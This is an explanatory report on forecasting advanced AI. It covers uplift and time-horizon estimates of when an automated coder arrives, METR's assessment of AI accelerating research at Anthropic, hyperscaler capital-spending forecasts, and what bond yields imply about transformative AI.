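- **Revenue.** The leading AI company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. The forecaster guesses how much such a company would earn when it first had an Automated Coder. But revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much compute the company uses to serve customers.

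Each author weights uplift, time horizons and revenue, then combines them. The project gives uplift the most weight because the level that corresponds to an Automated Coder is clearer for uplift than for the other two. The authors also think uplift follows an exponential trend more closely than time horizons do.

A simple version of the uplift method uses three numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, estimated that AI made engineers twice as fast in August 2026 (an uplift of 2x), that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20x, and that uplift minus one was doubling every five months. The method subtracts one because an uplift of 1x means no help. Uplift minus one has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) = 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. The forecast for an Automated Coder is therefore about May 2028.

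The answer changes a lot with the inputs. A doubling time of 3.5 months shortens the wait to 15 months. If the uplift today is only 1.2x and the doubling time is still five months, the wait lengthens to 33 months.

The evidence on today's uplift is poor. In February, METR (2026) reported that its experiment with software developers had probably underestimated the benefit, because developers who expected AI to help a lot were less likely to take part or to submit the tasks where it would help most. Surveys can overestimate the benefit. Respondents to a May survey by METR (2026) estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026, which implies that the gain above 1x doubled about every seven months. But they forecast only 2.5x for March 2027, which implies a doubling time of about 20 months.

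Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate the productivity gain from AI coding tools using Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He calculated that, if the code was as good and as concise as before, the tools had more than doubled researchers' effective output under every standard economic model he tried, though some of his colleagues disagree.

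In August, Kokotajlo gave a Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, the earliest forecast in the group. Brendan Halstead's settings gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, which he lowered to 60% because he thought the model was too confident. All these forecasts assumed that developers would go as fast as the technology allowed.

### METR's estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research

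METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data and employees. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR said the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

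Most of the published support comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval doesn't include uncertainty from the choice of method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. To explain that lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

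METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. In informal polls, employees using the newest internal model said they were about 12 times as productive, but Infobae reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. He defended the redactions, saying the details could help others go faster.

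A twofold speed-up of overall progress would be a large effect, because training compute also contributes to progress. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, or about 2.2 doublings. Algorithmic efficiency, growing 3.5-fold a year, adds 1.8 doublings, for a total of 4.0. If AI sped up the total 1.7-fold while training compute kept growing at its old rate, algorithms would have to provide 4.6 doublings a year, about 2.5 times their old pace.

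### How the November forecast used the estimate

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised the AI Futures forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculated that METR's figures implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI (taking 80% of the extra speed in the benchmark estimate gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). In August, the forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings.

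The AI Futures Model produces a forecast by running many simulations, each with different values drawn from distributions for the uncertain parameters. Lifland and colleagues kept those distributions unchanged and selected only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by about as much as METR estimated. In those runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. When they also required AI to be speeding up progress 1.2-fold in May 2026, the median moved later, because the runs that met this requirement showed slower growth between May and November than most of the others.

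They compared this result with several simpler extrapolations:

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Filtered AI Futures Model | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
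| Self-reported labour uplift | mid-2028 |

All the authors now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would match top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Several of the methods in the table rely on reports from the same company over the same few months, so they are less independent than they look. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, accepted the direction of the change but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%.

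Lifland and colleagues filter the runs, which conditions the forecast on something that METR believes has already happened. If METR is right, the filtered result replaces the old forecast. Whitfill and colleagues instead assume a spending path and calculate what follows if OpenAI's compute grows as planned, without claiming that it will.

As an invented example, suppose a model is run 1,000 times and a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives by the end of 2027 in 200 of the runs, so the forecast is 20%. In 40 of the 1,000 runs, AI has sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026, and the milestone arrives by the end of 2027 in 30 of those 40. Keeping only these 40 runs raises the forecast to 75%.

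This calculation treats 1.7 as certain. Suppose instead that a forecaster gives 1.7 a 60% chance of being right and 1.3 a 40% chance, and that 75% of runs with 1.7 and 25% of runs with 1.3 reach the milestone in time. The forecast is then 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 55%. METR's uncertainty is wider than in this example. If the 80% share stays fixed, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 corresponds to an AI-driven acceleration of 1.2 to 2.6, and the estimate from all developers' models gives an acceleration of only 1.3.

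Filtering also works badly when the evidence is surprising. If fewer than 4% of runs match, the new forecast depends on unusual combinations of parameters that the modelers had little reason to examine closely. The mismatch may also mean that the equations are wrong, which different parameter values won't fix. Lifland and colleagues looked for such errors but reached no firm conclusion. The November forecast also still assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, and METR's data doesn't show how likely that is.

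### Can AI progress speed up without more compute?

Whitfill and colleagues treat experimental compute as the only input to better algorithms. This excludes a *software-only singularity*, in which AI-written improvements accelerate AI progress without faster growth in compute. When they add human researchers as a second input, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small, but they assume that the number of researchers keeps growing at its usual rate. AI that does the research could add labour much faster.

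Their equations give a condition for self-sustaining acceleration. The version with labour gives labour a weight of 0.67 and experimental compute the rest. If compute is fixed, AI supplies all the labour, and 1% better algorithms produce φ% more labour, then algorithmic progress accelerates only if 0.67 × 0.95 × φ is greater than 1, which requires φ to exceed about 1.6. Below that, new ideas become harder to find at a faster rate than AI labour grows, and progress slows. The calculation also assumes that labour can keep substituting for experiments, which is disputed.

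In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concludes from METR's evidence that he had underestimated how much research labour a moderate gain in the ECI would bring. He argues that a roughly twofold speed-up from extra labour shows that experiments are not already a strict bottleneck. They could still become one later, and some better algorithms may work only in larger training runs. He now thinks full automation of AI research is much closer than he did before, but he only moderately raised his estimate of the chance that progress would keep accelerating after that.

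Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

METR's finding weakens Whitfill and colleagues' premise but does not refute it. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but Whitfill and colleagues' rule depends on total research compute. Under their model, a company could also speed up by greatly increasing its experimental compute. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, in an analysis cited in technology writer Ramez Naam's November critique, found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the acceleration. They left open how much of it came from AI.

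### Do benchmark horizons describe real work?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues that the capability measures themselves are misleading. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published data on how often AI completes tasks of various lengths in their own research. From these data, Naam calculates an 80% time horizon of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

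For comparison, he uses a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon on METR's tasks, so an index that rises 15 points a year implies a doubling every four months. Horizons estimated this way are 33 times as long as the one he found at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. Part of the gap arises because METR measures task length by the time a generally skilled programmer needs, while a specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times as fast. Even a tenfold difference would leave a gap of three- to fourfold.

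Naam finds that horizons in real work are growing more slowly than those on the benchmark, so a forecaster can't correct for the 33-fold gap just by moving the dates later. If both doubled every four months, the gap of about five doublings would be a constant lag of about 20 months. But from June to October 2026, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend, and the gap widened. This record covers only four months at one company, and researchers may give AI harder tasks as it improves, which would hold the success rate down.

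His evidence counts most against forecasts that use time horizons directly, including Whitfill and colleagues' projection and the horizon version of the AI Futures Model. The uplift version doesn't need to convert benchmark hours into real ones. But METR's acceleration estimate, which shaped the November forecast, is based largely on a benchmark index, AECI. METR acknowledges that AECI favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement. It also saw signs that AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of METR's summary.

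Naam's short horizons and METR's twofold acceleration can both be right. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting them. An assistant that completes a 16-minute task four times out of five can save a researcher a lot of time if its work is quick to check. A Superhuman AI Researcher would have to work without that checking, so slow growth in what AI can finish alone is a reason to expect such a system to arrive later than in the November forecast.

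## How is a spending path read from company plans and analysts' estimates?

Whitfill and colleagues based their projection on one company's spending plan, which soon went out of date. Forecasters can estimate a spending path for the whole industry from companies' signed contracts, their guidance to investors, analysts' estimates, or the forecasts of banks and research firms. Most of this evidence concerns the *hyperscalers*, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centres. Forecasters disagree about which companies belong to that group, and this accounts for much of the difference between their totals.

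### Signed commitments

Companies disclose large obligations to suppliers and landlords in their financial reports. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that at the end of September 2026, Google's parent Alphabet had $924 billion in future purchase commitments and another $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that had not yet started. Together these were more than five times its planned capex for the year.

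Contracts are strong evidence that a company will spend the money, because backing out is usually expensive. But Alphabet's agreements run for several years, and their total doesn't show how much is due each year. The total also includes energy, which is a running cost, not capex.

One company's commitment can also pay for another company's capex. In June, Google agreed to pay SpaceX about $920 million a month until mid-2029 to use roughly 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, The Tribune's *AI infrastructure struggling to keep pace with surging demand* reports. A forecaster who adds Google's payments to SpaceX's spending on those GPUs counts the same chips twice.

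### Company guidance

Guidance is a company's own statement of what it expects to spend. Fitzgerald's total of the 2026 guidance from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft was at least $640 billion in January, $720–745 billion in July and $720–740 billion in October. For 2027, the companies have mostly described their plans without giving numbers. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects capex to "increase significantly". Oracle expects its capex to peak in its 2027 and 2028 fiscal years and fall in 2029, according to *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出*, from the Taiwanese news site United Daily News (聯合新聞網).

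The companies don't all count the same things as capex. Microsoft's capex for the third quarter of 2026 was $45.2 billion including finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases, and $39.4 billion without them. *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta*, a German analysis of Nvidia's November results, uses the lower figure.

Microsoft's fiscal year ends in June, which also makes it easy to assign a figure to the wrong year. United Daily News, in *微軟資本支出低於預期*, assigned the company's $170 billion guidance to 2027. But the figure fits calendar 2026, where Fitzgerald puts it, because Microsoft had spent $118.1 billion in the first nine months of that year and expected to spend more than $50 billion in the last three.

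A company has reasons to announce high spending, since customers take a large budget as a sign that it will have capacity for them. Shareholders who worry about cash press for lower spending. When Amazon promised higher spending for 2027, it also predicted that its cloud business could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Suppliers can also disrupt a plan. Microsoft cut its guidance by $5 billion in October because other companies were late in delivering computing capacity it had arranged to use.

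### Analysts' consensus estimates

Most published estimates come from *sell-side* analysts, who work for banks and brokers. Data companies collect these estimates and average them into a consensus. Visible Alpha, for example, takes estimates directly from analysts' spreadsheets and covers companies that at least four analysts follow (Otto, 2026, *The Visible Alpha AI Monitor H1 2026 update*). Analysts already publish capex estimates for 2028, so the consensus extends further ahead than most company guidance.

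The consensus estimate still depends heavily on company guidance. According to Long's *AI弹药远远还没耗尽*, the June consensus for 2027 spending was $920 billion, which implied that growth would drop from 84% in 2026 to 22%. By September, the consensus for 2027 had reached $1.1 trillion. An analyst with no company figure for 2027 may find it safer to forecast a modest rise than to defend a large one. Analysts also have a reason to avoid criticizing company plans if their employers earn fees from the companies they cover.

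The usual consensus figure covers all capex by American hyperscalers, which differs from total AI investment. In *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026*, Goldman Sachs (2026) started with the August consensus of $794 billion. It added private and foreign companies, subtracted the hyperscalers' 2022 spending as a rough measure of non-AI capex, and removed finance leases where it could. This gave an estimate of about $1 trillion in AI investment worldwide, including $581 billion in the United States. The consensus was therefore about $200 billion below the global estimate and about $200 billion above the American one.

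### Research firms' own forecasts

Banks and research firms can depart from the consensus and explain why. Long reports that in June Goldman Sachs made two conditional projections of hyperscaler capex in 2027. Capex would reach about $1.1 trillion if AI added as much investment relative to GDP as the railway and car booms did (2–3%). Goldman based an upper limit of $1.4 trillion on how much cash the companies generate and how much the bond market could lend them.

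These forecasters have financial interests too. Banks earn fees when companies borrow to build data centres, and research firms sell their reports to the suppliers. Nvidia has the most direct interest. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, predicted in August that the five largest hyperscalers would spend about $1.3 trillion in 2027. Nvidia sees orders before anyone else, but it also benefits if customers believe their rivals are about to buy more.

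### How *Tracking Trillions* builds its baseline

*Tracking Trillions*, the source of the unit costs used earlier, estimates spending from expected chip sales instead of buyers' budgets. Lee and Greenbaum take estimates of Nvidia's future data-centre revenue and work out what else companies would have to build to use the chips. This method includes buyers that hyperscaler totals leave out. In the quarter that Nvidia reported in November, those buyers accounted for $47.5 billion of its $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue.

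Lee and Greenbaum first divide Nvidia's expected revenue by 0.75, assuming that Nvidia receives 75% of all spending on AI computing. They then use their unit costs to calculate how many standard GPUs the money buys and what the data centres and power supply for them cost. They leave out the share of data-centre space that companies can reuse, which rises from 15% in 2026 to 30% in 2031.

Suppose analysts expect Nvidia to sell $300 billion to data centres in 2026. Total spending on computing is then $400 billion, which buys about 5 million GPUs that need 17.9 GW. Data centres add $228 billion and power supply adds $45 billion, bringing total investment to $673 billion. Each dollar of expected Nvidia revenue therefore implies about $2.24 of investment.

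Lee and Greenbaum's baseline totals $7.6 trillion over six years, rising from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031. By the arithmetic above, the 2026 figure corresponds to Nvidia revenue of about $340 billion. The baseline uses estimates from 3 March and already looks low, because Nvidia's revenue in its latest quarter was equivalent to $430 billion a year. Lee and Greenbaum describe the estimates as Wall Street's, but in their charts they cite projections by Goldman's own research department, so the baseline may reflect one bank's view rather than an average.

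### What happens when one assumption changes

Lee and Greenbaum then vary the supply assumptions one at a time:

- **Building costs.** They try $11 million to $19 million per megawatt. With their other unit costs unchanged, this would move the six-year total to roughly $7.0–8.2 trillion. They note that people in the market now talk of $15–20 million, so the upper half of the range deserves more weight.
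- **Life of the chips.** They try three to seven years and call this the most influential assumption. But their published test measures depreciation, the part of the purchase price that a company charges against profit each year. A $50,000 chip costs about $16,700 a year over three years and $7,100 over seven, while the purchase price stays the same. The total changes only if companies replace chips sooner or later than the Nvidia sales estimates already imply.
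- **Type of chip.** Buyers could switch to cheaper custom chips. If they need a fixed amount of compute, they spend less. If they use the savings to buy more compute, as the baseline assumes, total spending hardly changes.
- **Delays.** As described earlier, these mostly change the timing of spending.

Lee and Greenbaum don't combine these tests into one range. For comparison, they cite market estimates of $4–8 trillion over five years. Testing the assumptions separately also misses combinations, such as expensive buildings that companies have to refit because new chips need more cooling.

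The method takes a market-based spending path from sales estimates, then tests what would follow if one assumption about supply changed. Lee and Greenbaum give no probabilities and state that the analysis is not a forecast of spending. Changing the assumed cost of a building doesn't test whether there will be enough demand to support Nvidia's expected sales.

### The newest forecasts for 2027 and 2028

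In October, the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce forecast that nine cloud companies would spend more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Goldman's September forecast covers five companies, according to United Daily News's *高盛預測 雲端大咖將放緩AI支出*. Goldman has also forecast AI investment by all companies worldwide, according to *AI降溫 華爾街預估* in World Journal (世界新聞網).

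| Forecast | Companies | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzgerald, 30 October | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft | $720–740 billion (guidance) | about $1 trillion | |
| Consensus, September | the same four and Oracle | | $1.1 trillion | |
| Goldman Sachs, September | the same five | $800 billion | $1.2 trillion | $1.4 trillion |
| TrendForce, 14 October | the same five, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu | $957 billion | above $1.5 trillion | |
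| Goldman Sachs, reported 19 November | all AI investment worldwide | $1.1 trillion | $1.8 trillion | |

TrendForce's and Goldman's forecasts for 2027 differ by about $300 billion, although their growth rates are close, at 60% and 54%. Applying Goldman's rate to TrendForce's nine companies would give $1.47 trillion, so the difference in growth rates explains only about $60 billion of the gap. The rest comes from the starting totals, which differ mainly because TrendForce includes four Chinese companies, though the two firms may also count the American ones differently.

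A change in which companies a forecast covers can also be mistaken for a change in expected spending. TrendForce first forecast that eight companies would spend more than $710 billion in 2026, as EMSNow's *Combined CapEx of Top Eight CSPs to Exceed $710 Billion in 2026* reports. In May, TrendForce (2026) forecast $830 billion for nine companies, having added ByteDance. The growth rates it published with each total imply that ByteDance accounted for about $40 billion of the $120 billion increase.

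Fewer forecasts cover 2028, and they point to a sharp slowdown. Goldman expects spending growth for its five companies to fall from about 100% in 2026 to 54% in 2027 and 12% in 2028. The possible limits it lists include shortages of electricity, labour and memory chips, and the companies' growing need to borrow. In July, UBS expected only 25% growth in 2027 and 6% in 2028, according to Read's *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*. Starting from $800 billion in 2026, those rates would give $1.06 trillion in 2028, about a quarter less than Goldman's figure.

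Some forecasts don't fit with company guidance. *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reports that an equity research firm projected $1.8 trillion in capital spending by the four largest hyperscalers through 2028. If that total starts with 2026, it leaves about $535 billion a year for 2027 and 2028, well below what the companies are spending now.

### How much of the growth is higher prices?

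A forecaster estimating compute from spending has to separate price rises from extra equipment. In October, TrendForce raised its forecast for 2027 growth in cloud providers' capital spending from 50% to 60%, which adds about $96 billion. United Daily News, in *研調：2027年 CSP 資本支出總額破1.5兆美元*, attributes the increase to higher server and component prices and to suppliers that want payment in advance, none of which adds compute.

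In the same forecast, shipments of AI servers grow by 36% in 2027, while their total value rises by 92%, from $479 billion to $920 billion. The average server therefore costs about 41% more. Some of the increase pays for newer, faster chips, but TrendForce attributes the higher prices mainly to shortages of components, especially memory.

Memory's share of this spending is hard to establish. In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) put memory at 47% of large cloud companies' capex in 2026 and 68% in 2027. If this refers to the same nine companies, they would spend roughly $940 billion on memory in 2027. Gartner (2026) forecast memory sales to all customers, including makers of phones and computers, at just over $1 trillion that year. TrendForce forecasts about $1.57 trillion, even after a cut in November, which makes its 68% share less implausible. But Alphabet spent 35% of its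 technical investment in the third quarter on data centres and the other 65% on all servers and networking, so memory can't take 68% unless that mix changes a lot.

The uncertainty about memory's share of the bill affects how much compute the spending buys. Suppose spending grows by 60% and memory prices rise by 50%. If memory was 30% of the original bill, the same equipment now costs 15% more, and the companies can buy 39% more of it. If memory was 47%, they can buy only 30% more.

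Buyers may also have brought orders forward to avoid later price rises, according to a warning from the research firm Dell'Oro reported in IEEE ComSoc's *Dell'Oro* (2026). That would raise spending in 2026 and lower it in 2027.

Lee and Greenbaum expect new factories to eventually bring memory prices back to normal. TrendForce now expects flash storage prices to fall during 2027 and working memory prices to level off in the second half of that year, according to United Daily News (*中系 CSP 需求下修壓抑價格展望*). Spending growth could then slow in 2028 without compute growth slowing as much.

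### Did the November market fall change the path?

The S&P 500 fell 4.4% on 5 November, two days after American voters backed limits on data centres in the midterm elections (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, attributed the fall to fears that the data-centre boom would end early.

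The fall came too late to affect the October guidance. Alphabet had already said it would give details of its 2027 spending with its fourth-quarter results, so its guidance is no test of investors' fears until then. Microsoft's $5 billion cut came before the elections.

Analysts' capex estimates were still rising, but more slowly. Hargreaves Lansdown's *AI stock sell-off*, published after the October results, put expected 2026 capex for the largest spenders at $781 billion, up from $520 billion in January. In *استمرار التشاؤم تجاه أسهم الذكاء الاصطناعي غير مبرر*, a column written after the elections, Peters reports that analysts' latest upward revisions for the next twelve months were the smallest since late 2023. The elections may not be the cause, since three hyperscalers had already spent less in the third quarter than analysts expected. Microsoft, one of the three, spent $5.5 billion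 less than the average estimate.

The research firms held to their forecasts. United Daily News's *2027科技產業大預測* reports that TrendForce repeated its figure of more than $1.5 trillion on the day of the fall. A week later, Goldman forecast that American spending on AI hardware and intellectual property would reach an annual rate of $1.4 trillion by the end of 2027 and saw only limited risk from the elections, according to CNA's *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027*.

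Investors were less confident. In Bank of America's November survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a capex cut within six months, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. Total spending could still rise if one company made such a cut. But in their latest quarter, the five largest spenders invested $31.8 billion more than their operations generated, so higher borrowing costs could force them to change their plans.

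Orders for storage chips gave an early indication of what buyers were doing. United Daily News reported in *中系CSP下修訂單* that, by 19 November, American cloud companies had raised their orders for 2027. Chinese companies, which were short of GPUs and held large stocks, had cut theirs by more than the American companies had raised theirs. TrendForce was concerned about large American data centres planned for 2028, many of which still need permits. If the elections delay those permits, it expects the effect to appear first in the second half of 2027, when companies would normally start buying parts for the data centres.

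## What do bond and share prices imply about future AI?

Bond and share prices depend partly on what investors think AI will do to the economy, so some economists use them to infer whether investors expect *transformative AI*. Here, that means AI that either changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did or kills everyone.

### The interest-rate argument

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, look at long-term *real interest rates*, the yearly return on bonds after inflation. Their argument has four steps:

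1. Investors who expect transformative AI soon expect to be either much richer or dead.
2. In both cases, money saved today will be worth less to them later, so they save less and borrow more.
3. When many people do this, real rates have to rise until enough of them are willing to lend.
4. Long-term real rates are not exceptionally high, so investors don't expect transformative AI soon.

In the blog post that preceded the paper, Chow and colleagues left open whether low rates mean that transformative AI is unlikely within 30 to 50 years or that markets badly underestimate how soon it will come.

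Bonds suit this argument better than shares because faster growth and a risk of extinction would both push interest rates up. Share prices might rise with faster growth but would fall with a risk of extinction.

Economists usually write the link between growth and interest rates as:

real rate = impatience + (aversion to uneven consumption × expected growth)

or r = ρ + γg. Impatience, ρ, is the extra return people want simply for waiting. Aversion to uneven consumption, γ, measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. At γ = 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to them. The last term, g, is the yearly growth in consumption that they expect. A yearly risk of extinction adds to the rate point for point, just as impatience does.

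Suppose impatience is 1% and γ is 1. Expected growth of 2% a year then gives a real interest rate of 3%. Halperin's rough benchmark for transformative AI is growth of 30% a year, which gives a rate of 31%. With 2% growth and a 5% yearly risk of extinction, the rate is 8%.

The rate on a 30-year bond reflects average expected growth over the bond's whole life. If investors are sure that growth will be 2% for 20 years and 30% for the next ten, average growth is 11.3% and the 30-year rate is 12.3%. That is far above any recent US rate, so the argument looks strong at first.

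### What if investors think a boom is only possible?

A modest chance of the same boom raises the rate much less than certainty would. Under the assumptions above, a dollar that the bond repays in 30 years is worth 41 cents today if growth stays at 2%, and 2.5 cents if the boom happens. An investor who gives the boom a 20% chance values the repayment at 0.8 × 41 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 33 cents, which corresponds to a yield of 3.7%.

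| Chance of the boom | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| 100% | 12.3% |

The bond keeps most of its value because it still pays off if there is no boom, when people need the money. Extinction risk also has little effect on yields, since a 20% chance that nobody will be alive to collect lowers the bond's price by 20%, which over 30 years adds only 0.7 percentage points to its annual yield. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors aren't confident of a boom, but weak evidence that they rule one out.

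### Real yields and their other causes

The American 30-year real rate was 1.6% in May 2023, according to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). By 31 March 2026 it had reached 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years, according to Halperin in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses the May 2026 rate, which was still about 2.7%.

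In the formula, a one-year real rate depends on growth over the next year, so it shows very little about the 2040s. Yet the 2023 paper also treats a one-year real rate of 1.2% as completely inconsistent with artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 20 years.

If AI explained the whole 1.15-point rise in the bond's yield since 2023, the rise would be consistent with the chance that AI will make the bond's repayment worthless going from zero to roughly 30%. Other causes probably explain most of the rise. Halperin thinks monetary policy and the fight against inflation are probably why yields have risen since the pandemic. He adds that AI companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres, and that this borrowing includes a Meta bond of about $27 billion. Such borrowing can raise interest rates even if the boom never comes.

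Economists don't agree on the effects of government policy either. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) describe a debate over the natural rate, the real interest rate that neither stimulates nor slows the economy. Stephen Miran, then a governor of the Federal Reserve, argued that recent fiscal policy, including higher tariffs, was pushing the natural rate down strongly. According to the newsletter The Overshoot, the effects of even a real acceleration in productivity would be unclear and would depend on how much the new technology raised the returns on investment.

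Halperin accepts that an expected rise in growth from 2–3% to 5% would be hard to detect in yields. He uses interest rates as a "simple gut check" on growth of 10% or 30% within the next decade or two.

### Can informed investors move the price?

The argument also assumes that the investors who set bond prices have thought about AI. Many people in San Francisco who expect transformative AI have put money and careers into AI companies, but they may not trade government bonds. Halperin replies that markets are good at forecasting and that prices reflect expectations many years ahead. A few well-funded investors could correct a price if they were confident it was wrong.

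They would need to be able to profit from it, though. An investor who expects higher rates can *short* a long-term bond, which means borrowing it, selling it and hoping to buy it back for less. If the 30-year real yield rises from 2.75% to 3.75% over a year, a bond that makes a single payment at the end loses about 23% of its value, and the investor makes money. If the yield falls to 1.75% instead, the bond gains about 37%, and the investor loses money. A fall in yields can therefore bankrupt an investor in 2027 even if their forecast about AI in 2045 is right.

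The investor's bet pays off as soon as others change their minds, even if AI hasn't arrived yet. People can also act on the belief by saving less. But few households can borrow against a boom that their bank doesn't expect, so believers without much wealth have little effect on rates. Someone who expects extinction can benefit only by spending sooner, because nobody could collect on a bet afterwards.

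These obstacles make it plausible that prices underreact to AI, but they don't show by how much.

### Do the gains reach the people who buy bonds?

In the formula, g is the growth that bond buyers expect in their own consumption. If the economy grows by 11% a year but bond buyers expect their own consumption to stay flat, the real rate in the example above is 1%.

Caleb Maresca modelled this possibility, and Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) summarises the results. In the model, AI raises growth from 2% to 11%, yet the risk-free rate falls to near zero. Most of the gains go to people who own shares and other risky assets. Savers who hold safe bonds may lose labour income, so they want to save more. The *equity premium*, the extra return investors demand for holding shares, rises from 6% to over 20%.

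Ricardo Caballero gets a similar result in a model where bond buyers don't become poorer. AI instead enriches households that already save a large part of their wealth, and their extra saving lowers interest rates. The economist Scott Sumner doesn't find such models' assumptions about income distribution plausible. The disagreement is about who will own AI and what will happen to wages, neither of which can be inferred from bond yields.

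Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises the further objection that growth could affect saving differently depending on what AI produces. If AI mostly produces more of what people already buy, an extra dollar will matter less in the future. If it produces things that money can't buy today, such as a cure for a fatal disease, people may want to save more to afford them.

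### How bond yields moved when new models came out

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines whether bond yields move when investors get news about AI, rather than whether yields are high. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. It measures US government bond yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after, and repeats the analysis with 15 days on each side.

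Yields fell and stayed lower for about six weeks, with an average drop of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities. Yields on inflation-protected bonds followed the same pattern. Andrews and Farboodi also found declines in an earlier version of the paper, which covered only 2023 and 2024. Under the standard argument, yields should rise, because a better model should make people expect faster growth.

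They picked random dates in the same years 5,000 times to check whether this was chance. If releases had no effect, a result as extreme as theirs would occur about 4% of the time with the 15-day window and 13% with the 30-day window, after a correction for testing many bonds at once. A second test, which shifts the yield data in time while keeping the release dates fixed, gave 8% and 15%. The evidence is fairly good for the shorter window and weak for the longer one.

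Andrews and Farboodi then separated good news from bad using Metaculus, a forecasting platform. The median date that its users gave for general AI moved earlier around 17 releases (good news) and later around the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around the good-news releases. Under the random-date test, the chance of a result that extreme was 0.7% for the shorter window and 4% for the longer. The bad-news releases had no clear effect, although one might expect them to raise yields. Even they may have been mildly good news, since on average they raised Metaculus's estimate of the chance of human-level AI before 2040.

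The main weakness is the small, crowded sample. Releases came so close together, especially in 2025, that most trading days fall inside at least one 30-day window. Yields also started falling before the releases, which makes it harder to be sure that AI was the cause, though outside testers' early access could explain the timing. The pattern around good-news releases kept the same direction when Andrews and Farboodi dropped up to three dates or controlled for other economic news.

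The size of the effect is also hard to take literally. If 30 releases had each permanently lowered yields by 0.1 percentage points, yields would have fallen by three points in total. Instead, the 30-year real yield rose by more than a point between May 2023 and March 2026. Other forces may have outweighed AI, or part of the decline after each release may have been temporary.

### Why would good AI news lower yields?

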